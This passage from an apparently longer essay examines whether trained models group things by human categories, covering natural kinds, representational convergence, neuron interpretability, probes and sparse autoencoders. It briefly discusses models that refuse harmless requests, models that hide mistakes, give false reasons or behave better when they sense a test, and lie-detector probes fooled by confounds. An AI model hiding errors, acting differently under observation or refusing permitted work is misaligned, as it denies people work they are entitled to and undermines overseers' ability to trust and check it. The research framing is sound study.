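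Whether a category is natural in the world and whether a model follows it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model to label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Most of the poisonous specimens in the training set belong to a museum, whose staff photographed them next to a ruler.

| Category | Natural in the world? | Followed by the model? | Behaviour on new photographs |
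| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death caps (a species) | Yes | Yes | The model labels them poisonous from any angle and in any light |
| Mushrooms containing amatoxins (a family of poisons) | Yes | No | A small brown mushroom with the poison gets the same label as its harmless lookalike |
| Mushrooms next to a ruler | No | Yes | Putting a ruler next to a supermarket mushroom changes its label to "poisonous" |
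| Mushrooms photographed on a Tuesday | No | No | The day makes no difference |

A biologist who assumed that the model uses natural kinds would be right about the death caps and the Tuesdays. The same assumption would make the model look safer than it is around amatoxins, and the biologist wouldn't think to check for the ruler. The refusals that Xue and colleagues studied are a real example of the ruler's row. To a considerable extent, the model's refusals followed how closely a request resembled one developer's training requests, and that resemblance isn't a natural kind.

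The table doesn't record whether people find a category familiar. People can easily miss a familiar category such as "next to a ruler" because they don't expect it to matter. They may also wrongly credit a model with using a category like "dangerous" because the word comes to mind so readily.

One could object that "next to a ruler" is a natural kind, though a very local one. Valero equates naturalness with degree of projectibility, so on that view the category is somewhat natural for this model.

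Whether we call the ruler a natural kind matters less than what it helps to predict, which is this model's behaviour and hardly anything else. That narrow use doesn't make the category a matter of opinion. Scholz and Vosgerau point out that human minds are the way they are whatever theory people hold about them, and the same is true of a trained model. The museum's habits explain why the model follows the ruler, but the tester still has to discover that it does.

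A better objection is that any learner should come to use the world's own kinds, because they support so many predictions. Naturalness therefore probably deserves some weight in a tester's prior odds. But the problem of the boulder and the bear comes up again. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on its training examples, and a model can score well on the museum's photographs by relying on the ruler. If the developer also penalises a missed poisonous mushroom more heavily than a false alarm, the model will tend to call too many mushrooms poisonous, like the forager who avoids them all.

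### Is "deceptive" one thing?

Boyd's account suggests a test for the trait words people apply to models. This use is close to the original one, since Magnus notes that Boyd introduced property clusters to make sense of kinds such as rationality and moral goodness, before biological species became the standard example.

The word "deceptive" helps predict a language model's behaviour only if something in the model makes the behaviours it covers occur together. A tester might apply the word to a model that hides its mistakes, gives false reasons for what it did, or behaves better when the prompt suggests a test. Someone who has seen one of these behaviours and calls the model deceptive is predicting the others. This often works with people, because a person with something to hide has a motive for all of them. In a model, the behaviours could have separate origins. It might hide mistakes because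 graders gave higher scores to reports that mentioned none, and give false reasons because it learned from text in which people rationalise what they have done. Finding one behaviour would then be little reason to expect the others.

The easiest evidence to collect is whether two behaviours occur together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model hides a mistake in 10% of tasks and gives false reasons in 10%. If the two behaviours are unrelated, both should occur in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of tasks. If both occur in 6%, then seeing one raises the chance of the other from 10% to 0.06/0.10 = 60%.

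That is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because hard tasks might provoke both symptoms separately. The philosopher Matthew Slater would say that a stable cluster is enough for induction even if one doesn't know what holds it together. Valero retells Slater's example of three friends, Peg, Ralph and Quinn, who like to spend time together, so seeing one of them in the mall is a good sign that the other two are there. This works well as long as the tester stays in the mall. One can expect to find them together at the beach too if they enjoy each other's company, but not if they merely catch the same bus to the mall.

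A stronger test is to change one symptom and see whether the others change too. The developer trains the model to admit its mistakes, using no examples that involve giving reasons, and then measures how often the model gives false reasons. If that rate falls from 10% to 3%, something in the model probably connects the two symptoms. If it stays at 10% while the model almost stops hiding mistakes, that is some evidence against a common mechanism, but the training may have suppressed one symptom without changing the underlying cause. Researchers who can edit a model's activations can also look for a single internal state that affects all the symptoms when they change it.

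Either experiment needs a control. Training might make the model more cautious or its answers shorter, which would make false reasons rarer along with other content. So the developer should also measure behaviour unrelated to deception, such as accuracy at arithmetic, and check that it hasn't changed.

The anglerfish show why testers shouldn't rely on co-occurrence alone. A model with a single disposition to mislead might lie when a user asks a direct question and omit information when the user doesn't ask. The two behaviours would then rarely appear in the same conversation, and a tester who only counted how often they appeared together would conclude that they were unrelated. Intervening on the disposition should change both.

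The word may also cover two clusters, as "jade" covers two minerals. The tester can then keep the predictions that hold for both and use separate words for the rest. Something like this seems to have happened with refusal, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model's judgement of harm and its tendency to refuse can change independently. Traits that seem separate can also change together, as when Hunter and colleagues trained models to be cooperative and found that they became more punitive.

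Craver's objection is less serious here than in metaphysics. People may well disagree about whether two connected processes in a network are one mechanism or two, but they can still agree in advance on what should happen to false reasons when the developer trains away hidden mistakes. The result will be the same however they count the mechanisms.

### Do models inherit human categories?

One could reply that language models, unlike alpacas, learn from text that people wrote. To predict how a passage continues after the word "deceptive", a model has to learn a lot about how people use that word. In Hatef's terms, entrenchment in language would carry over into the model. This is a good reason to give human categories better prior odds for a language model than for an alpaca, but several things would have to be established before a tester could rely on it.

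Most importantly, the model must follow the category in the behaviour at issue, not merely be able to use it. Human text also contains grue, orcs and quaddition, and a model may explain grue correctly without sorting emeralds by it. The model that Xue and colleagues trained had also learned from human text and presumably could tell a maths problem from a burglary, yet further training led it to refuse both. A category learned from human text must therefore still guide the model's behaviour after any later training.

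A defender of the reply would also have to show that the model draws the category's boundary where people do. Agreement on typical cases is weak evidence of this, because the rival descriptions agree on those cases too. People also disagree about what is dangerous, so the defender should say whose boundary the model has inherited.

Trait words have a further gap, because text describes people who hide mistakes and also lie about their reasons, but it doesn't give a model the motives that connect the two behaviours in a person. A model could still learn from such descriptions that the behaviours go together, and this learned association would itself be a mechanism of the kind Boyd's account requires. But the association might hold in situations people often write about and fail in ones they rarely write about, such as a software agent reporting to another software agent at the end of a long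 task. Researchers can measure how closely models' groupings agree with people's, but even close agreement wouldn't show which of those groupings a model's behaviour follows in a situation like that.

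## Whether trained models come to share human categories

A model could acquire human categories from human text. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the structure of the world would lead almost any capable learner to roughly the same categories as people. If so, human-chosen features would have a good prior chance of matching a model's categories, even if the model was trained on no text.

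### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural in this sense. Wentworth argues that little of the information about a system matters far away from it. To predict how a car will affect traffic at the next junction, one needs its position, speed and size, and can ignore nearly everything about its molecules. Wentworth claims that human concepts are mostly short summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learning systems would find about the same ones. Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

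A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* pointed out that the hypothesis could mean that our abstractions are useful, which is easy to accept, or that they are the only good ones, which is a much stronger claim. The commenter thinks competing schools of scientists are evidence against the stronger claim. A tester needs something close to it, because a model could otherwise have learned a different set of abstractions that works just as well. Testing the hypothesis directly would require a way to find the abstractions in an environment without relying on human judgement, and Wentworth hoped to build such an "abstraction thermometer". *Natural Abstractions*, a later review, formally proved several of the theoretical results but criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

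### Measuring whether two models group things alike

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a related claim that is easier to measure. They proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge towards a common representation of the world, whether the data are text, images or something else.

A vision model and a language model produce lists of numbers with different lengths and no shared meaning, so one can't compare the lists directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Take n photographs with captions. For photograph i, find the k other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, and call this set A(i). Do the same for caption i with the language model to get B(i). The score for that pair is

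s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

and the overall score is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if the two models always pick the same neighbours, and about k/n if they pick at random. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with much larger collections. On the original 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, meaning that they shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. When the collection grew to 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so collection size alone can't explain the fall.

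In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because there are few other cars to choose from. With millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours compared to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable. Both models group cars together but differ in which cars they treat as most alike.

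Any coarse grouping would put the filing-cabinet burglary close to its lawful version, since they share most of their words, but whether a model refuses the lawful version depends on finer distinctions. Human-chosen features often fail at this level of detail.

### What is converging, and whether it continues

Researchers disagree about what the convergence consists of. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a common measure of overall similarity rises with the width and depth of the networks, regardless of what they have learned. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but shared neighbourhoods remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods covered about 1% of a small collection, so they were coarse too. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and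 colleagues (2026) found that models converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less on how far apart the items are. These results are compatible because models can converge on roughly which items belong together without converging on how similar those items are.

It is also unclear whether better models will keep converging. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent ones did not follow the trend Huh and colleagues had reported. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Koepke and colleagues also saw agreement rise with longer captions, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Both teams found that agreement between vision and language models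 remains well below agreement between two models of the same type.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to the data and so expect it to persist at any scale. In models that handle both images and text, they also used the mismatch to induce a generalisation failure they had predicted. Models built from better-matched parts had fewer of the known failures.

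The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that changed a model's behaviour. It relies on the "Jacobian lens", which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is about to put into words. For each word, the lens gives the direction in the model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word, now or later. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligns these directions in vision and language models. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image. The model changed its report of what object was in that region but not its reports of other regions.

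This seems to conflict with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. Both results probably hold, because the directions for words are only part of what a model represents. The lens also starts from a list of words or class labels, so it would miss any category that has no name, even one the models share.

Similarity scores can also be high when models have not learned the same categories. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On one standard measure of similarity, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained networks scored 0.612. An untrained network has learned no categories, so much of the similarity must come from the shared architecture. Among trained models, agreement was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

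Nearly all of this work compares models with each other. Two models could agree on a category that no person uses, or could agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compared five network architectures with 20 people. Models trained on abstract symbols were more accurate than models trained on realistic images, but the image-trained models' responses were more like people's, even when the researchers compared them with symbol-trained versions of about the same accuracy.

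### Whether greater ability widens the gap

Hewitt and colleagues accept that machines and people have come to share more concepts as machines have learned to write poems and code, but they think we can infer little from this about what happens once machines overtake people. They argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since by definition such systems do things we don't yet know how to do. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and AlphaGo won the game, but nobody has yet worked out what general concept, if any, lay behind the move.

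Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. So a concept can be new to people and still be learnable. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, which makes it a poor guide to systems trained on human writing.

I find the argument convincing about new concepts but much less so about existing ones. A model could gain many concepts that people lack and keep using "dangerous" much as people do, in which case "it refuses dangerous requests" would still predict its behaviour well. How well such an explanation predicts a behaviour depends on whether that behaviour relies on one of the new concepts.

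Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. One piece of evidence for human concepts is transfer learning, in which developers reuse a network trained for one task on another. Its success would be surprising if the network had learned only tricks specific to the original task. Adversarial examples are evidence for non-human concepts. These are inputs with changes that people would barely notice or would consider irrelevant, but that change the network's answer. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues indicating that image networks learn texture patterns that people don't use. These patterns help predict the correct label, so training doesn't remove them.

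Language models have become more like people in some relevant ways. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that training on large amounts of data can give networks new inductive biases, meaning tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. They think networks are closer than ever to people in their ability to combine familiar ideas. But they also report that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, though these changes wouldn't make the request seem less dangerous to a person.

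### Making a model choose between two features

An experimenter can reveal a learner's inductive biases by giving it examples that fit two rules and seeing which rule it follows. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of telling learners that "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One might infer that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because the numbers continue in order. Another might prefer "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original.

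Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, ran such tests with shape and colour on three models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o families. From a very young age, people who learn a name for a new object tend to extend it to things of the same shape. The researchers photographed a new set of simple toy objects, so the images couldn't have been in the training data, and also described the objects in text. They used three tasks:

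- In one, the model saw three objects with the same shape, the same colour and an invented name. It then had to say whether the name applied to an object that matched only in shape, or only in colour.
- In another, it learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube.
- The odd-one-out task used three to six objects. All but two were identical, one of the others differed only in colour, and the last differed only in shape.

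The researchers subtracted the share of choices based on colour from the share based on shape, so a model that always used shape would score 1 and one that always used colour would score −1. On average the models moderately favoured shape, but the preference differed between images and text in all three (p < 0.001 for two and p = 0.015 for the third). The shape preference was stronger with images in both naming tasks, but in the odd-one-out task this was true only for Gemini. The other two models favoured shape more with text in that task, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude.

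All three models also relied more on shape after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same phrase with colour first (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human language, in which people often mention the most important property first. If so, the models share a human habit, but few people would include it in an explanation of how a model sorts toys.

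Newer models have replaced these three and may have different preferences. The experiment is still a clear example of a missing category, because a photograph of a red cube and both written versions have the same shape and colour, yet the models generalise from them differently.

### What a single neuron responds to

One could also look for a model's categories in its parts, such as its neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number. For years many researchers believed that most neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders.

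Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In early audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and researchers didn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on the cutoff for including weak activations.

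In a follow-up on another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The result is useful, but random text is an easy comparison, because a description can separate passages that strongly activate a neuron from random ones and still be wrong about near misses. For example, one neuron in the study responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "tornado", so the label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time even though it leaves out "tornado".

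*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. The paper found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Even if these findings hold for most neurons, a neuron can have one main function that doesn't match a human word. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. This single function is easy to state once someone has found it, but nobody would have put Gospels and password crackers in the same category beforehand. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

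Cammarata describes another neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is understandable, but the resulting category reflects how the neuron developed during training. The categories also depend on the size of the network. In the image models that Cammarata trained, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The word "car" fits the neuron in the small networks better, though both arrangements are orderly.

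Human categories of practical interest may also be spread over many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels presumably help because they show which text people consider harmful.

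Understanding every neuron would still leave the problem of adding them up. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. A sentence like "it refuses dangerous requests" would have to summarise the combined effect of all of them. (inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.)

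### Why agreement on ordinary inputs leaves unusual ones open

In the example of the hypothetical model that sorts mushrooms, suppose that every poisonous specimen in the museum's photographs lies next to a ruler and no edible one does. Let p(x) be 1 if photograph x shows a poisonous mushroom and 0 otherwise, and let r(x) be 1 if it shows a ruler and 0 otherwise. Then p and r are equal on all of the museum's photographs.

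A network whose representation tracks only p and another whose representation tracks only r would therefore get a perfect similarity score on those photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general point that if two things always occur together, a measure of how representations vary together can't show which of them a network represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

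Two networks can behave differently even if their representations are identical on every possible input. Suppose both represent each photograph as the pair (p(x), r(x)). Network A computes its answer as 1·p(x) + 0·r(x), and network B as 0·p(x) + 1·r(x), where 1 means "poisonous". They agree on all the museum's photographs. But if a photograph shows a supermarket mushroom beside a ruler, the pair is (0, 1), so network A answers 0 and network B answers 1. Comparing their representations could not have predicted this, because the networks differ in how they use them.

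Better training on the same photographs wouldn't help. Freiesleben notes that if every mistake counts equally, the best possible predictor gives the most probable label,

f*(x) = the y that maximises P(Y = y | X = x),

but this fixes the answer only for inputs that can occur in the training distribution. If supermarket mushrooms beside rulers never occur there, A and B can both be optimal. The choice between them then depends on the network's inductive biases.

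Broader data would help, since a few edible mushrooms photographed beside rulers would count against B. Large models train on far more varied material than one museum's collection, which is the best reason to expect fewer such surprises from them. But the problem remains for requests that people rarely write down. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar concern about the neuron studies: how easy a model is to interpret depends on the prompts studied, but a major reason to interpret it is to anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations.

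## Looking for a human concept inside a model

A tester can start with a human concept and use a probe to search the model's activations for it, rather than studying a neuron and then trying to name what it responds to. A successful search doesn't show that the model groups cases by the concept and will treat new cases accordingly. The probe may have found something else that usually accompanies the concept, and the model may not use what the probe found.

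### Building a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model represents requests as dangerous.

1. Choose the concept and write down what counts as an instance of it.
2. Collect requests and label each one, with z = 1 for dangerous and z = 0 for harmless.
3. Run the model on every request x and record its activations a⁽ˡ⁾(x) at some layer l, often at the last token, so that the model has already processed the whole request.
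4. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. Score the classifier on requests it hasn't seen, first from the same collection and then from other sources, with different writers, topics or languages.

The classifier is usually linear. A common choice is logistic regression:

P(z = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a⁽ˡ⁾(x) + b))).

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the training labels as probable as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a request as dangerous if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

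Many researchers report a probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model, so an accuracy of 87.8% means little by itself. One useful comparison is a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Such probes can do surprisingly well because an untrained network still preserves a lot of information about its input.

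The last step matters most for prediction. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to read language learners' proficiency from models' activations. Performance dropped by 37.9% on data outside the training distribution, apparently because the probes relied on the language and topic of the texts.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe for "poisonous" would be right every time in both mushroom networks, A and B, even though B bases its answers on the number for the ruler. Both networks store one number for poison and another for the ruler, and the probe only has to copy the number for poison.

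Real networks also carry information that doesn't help with their task. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, as would happen if every sentence were in the past tense. The property was useless for the task, but probes could learn to predict it from the models' activations.

A probe can also mislead because a powerful enough classifier may learn the labels while using little information from the model's activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a meaningless control task. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as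 a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can do the control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

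Researchers disagreed about whether this was the right control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random labels look nothing like language, since "love" would always have to be a noun or always a verb, and that the best way to solve a control task is simply to memorise the labels. The paper also argued, as Belinkov reports, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so that a probe's complexity adds to the total.

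I suspect much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is how much information the activations contain, and another is how easily something can extract it. A tester who wants to predict behaviour needs to answer a third question, whether the model itself extracts that information.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.284 AUC on average in one model and 0.263 in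 the other.

None of these controls can distinguish network A from network B. To do that, the tester has to intervene by replacing the activations a with a + αw, where α sets the size of the push, and letting the rest of the model run. If pushing along the "danger" direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, then something along that direction affects refusal. In the mushroom networks, changing the ruler number from 0 to 1 changes B's answer but not A's. An intervention still doesn't establish that the name is right, because the direction may carry other things besides danger.

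### When a concept comes with a confound

In an invented example, a tester trains a probe to detect danger using 1,000 requests, half of them dangerous. The people who wrote the requests phrased 475 of the 500 dangerous ones as commands and 475 of the 500 harmless ones as questions. A probe that detects only commands therefore labels 95% of the requests correctly.

Now the tester tries requests from a source where phrasing is unrelated to danger. Half of the dangerous requests are commands, and so are half of the harmless ones. The same probe is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. In general, its accuracy equals the share of cases where the concept and the confound agree. If attackers learn to phrase dangerous requests as polite questions, its accuracy can fall well below 50%.

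Fitting a probe does not favour the real concept if a confound is easier to read from the activations. Suppose the activations yield two yes/no readings, one of phrasing, which matches the label 95% of the time, and one of danger, which matches it 92% of the time, with independent errors. The best way to combine them is to add up their evidence, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for phrasing and ln(0.92/0.08) ≈ 2.44 for danger. Because the evidence from phrasing is larger, the combined answer follows phrasing whenever the two disagree, so the best possible probe on the training data gives exactly the same answers as one that ignores danger.

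The tester can catch the mistake by separately scoring the 50 requests they already have in which danger and phrasing don't match. A probe that detects phrasing gets all 50 wrong, while one that detects danger should get about 46 right. More requests from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake. A control task wouldn't either, because the activations do encode phrasing and the probe hasn't memorised anything.

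This seems to have happened with lie detectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, which led researchers to suspect that the probes had found something that only correlated with truth in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this suspicion on eight published probes, using datasets built so that truth and a suspected confound would lead a probe to opposite answers.

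In one of these datasets, the task is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes tended to rank the false answers as more truthful, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39. These seven were mostly tracking whether the model had followed its instructions. The eighth scored 0.956 here but ranked false answers above true ones on some of the other tests.

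Another test used personas such as a flat-earther. Most probes did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona, but the system prompt alone was enough to tell the two apart. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Anyone building a lie detector has to choose what counts as a lie, since a model playing a flat-earther says what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as the default assistant. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test but might still be a good detector of something else.

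They also trained a new probe, adding examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that compliance no longer correlated with truth. It scored 1.000 on the compliance test and 0.976 with shared persona prompts. The compliance score is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confound. The persona score is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas of this kind. But other confounds probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, one of the published probes scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with shared persona prompts.

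### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If the units of a sparse autoencoder corresponded to the model's own categories, a probe built from a few of them might be less likely to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. They explain in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they chose a wide range of hard tasks to avoid testing only the cases that were easiest to study.

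For each task, they took the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with five simple methods applied to the raw activations. They then tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the options would help a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of data, adding them made the results slightly worse. With little data or very uneven classes, it brought no meaningful improvement. A direct comparison on data with many wrong labels also showed no advantage.

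They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs, such as text in another language. Here too, plain logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better. One unit, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label fit every English case, but so did "mentions of living rooms in English", which turned out to be the right description.

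The researchers first suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant units, so they had a language model rank the units by their descriptions and dropped those that looked unrelated to the task. On two tasks, this raised AUC on altered inputs by only 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the alterations had lowered it. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from relevant units that stop responding.

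Descriptions of units can be wrong in other ways. A unit that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had the automated description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another unit separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. The researchers looked at which text most activated the logistic regression and found that it had learned the same shortcut.

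One result does favour sparse autoencoders. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about 25% of the labels were wrong according to a vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single autoencoder unit that fired on bad grammar did considerably better than logistic regression, presumably because nobody had trained the unit on the wrong labels. The autoencoders were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

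### The feature that transfers

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages paired with questions. In half of the examples, the passage didn't answer the question. They searched a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 units for the individual units that best predicted answerability, and trained ordinary linear probes on the same examples.

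On new SQuAD questions, the linear probes were right about 90% of the time and the best units about 80%. Transfer to other datasets was uneven for both:

- On short passages in the style of SQuAD, a few of the top units matched the linear probe.
- On equations, where a problem is unanswerable if it contains an undefined variable, the probe and several units did well.
- On questions about the ages of people, some of them celebrities and some invented, a few units did well and the probe did badly.
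- On yes/no questions from a collection called BoolQ, the units did badly.

Those figures come from a late layer. Results were generally worse at an earlier layer, even though searching within the equations, celebrities and BoolQ datasets found units there with an accuracy of over 80%. The search on SQuAD had picked different units, and a tester with only SQuAD would have had no way to find the better ones.

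Heindrich and colleagues blame the search. Another possibility is that "answerable", like "jade", is one word for several things, and the model handles a missing fact, an undefined variable and an unknown person separately. In that case, we would see one unit per dataset. A better search would fix the first problem, but the second requires replacing "answerable" with several words.

The usual precautions wouldn't have revealed the problem to the tester. Five rewordings of the prompt made little difference to either method. Combining up to five units raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single unit on the other datasets. Linear probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot.

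When the researchers trained on BoolQ instead, transfer could be much worse. That dataset's unanswerable examples pair questions with passages from similar examples, which captures only one way a question can be unanswerable.

Selection is difficult for ordinary probes too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tried to improve deception probes by restricting them to the directions most likely to transfer, but ranking the directions on the training data did not recover the right ones, and neither did ranking them on the target data.

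### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give a reason why linear probes can fail even without a badly chosen dataset. Suppose a model represents concepts by adding up directions. Let z list how strongly each concept is present, and let the columns of a matrix W be the concepts' directions. The activations are then

y = Wz.

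If y represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, their directions have to overlap. Each concept is still represented linearly, but a linear probe may be unable to recover it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two dimensions and three concepts, each either present or absent. "Dangerous" adds (1, 0) to the activations, "about chemistry" adds (0, 1), and "fictional" adds (−2, 1). The tester's training data contain dangerous chemistry requests, at (1, 1), and fictional chemistry requests, at (−2, 2). A straight line midway between these points separates them, but a dangerous request inside a story, at (−1, 1), falls on the harmless side.

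No other line would work in general. A harmless chemistry request lies at (0, 1), halfway between the dangerous chemistry request and the dangerous story, so any line with both dangerous requests on one side has the harmless one there too. If at most two concepts are present at a time, someone who knew the three directions could still identify the dangerous story, because only "dangerous" plus "fictional" produces (−1, 1).

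Sparse coding does this calculation for each input separately. It looks for a short list of concepts that adds up to the observed activations, by choosing the h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

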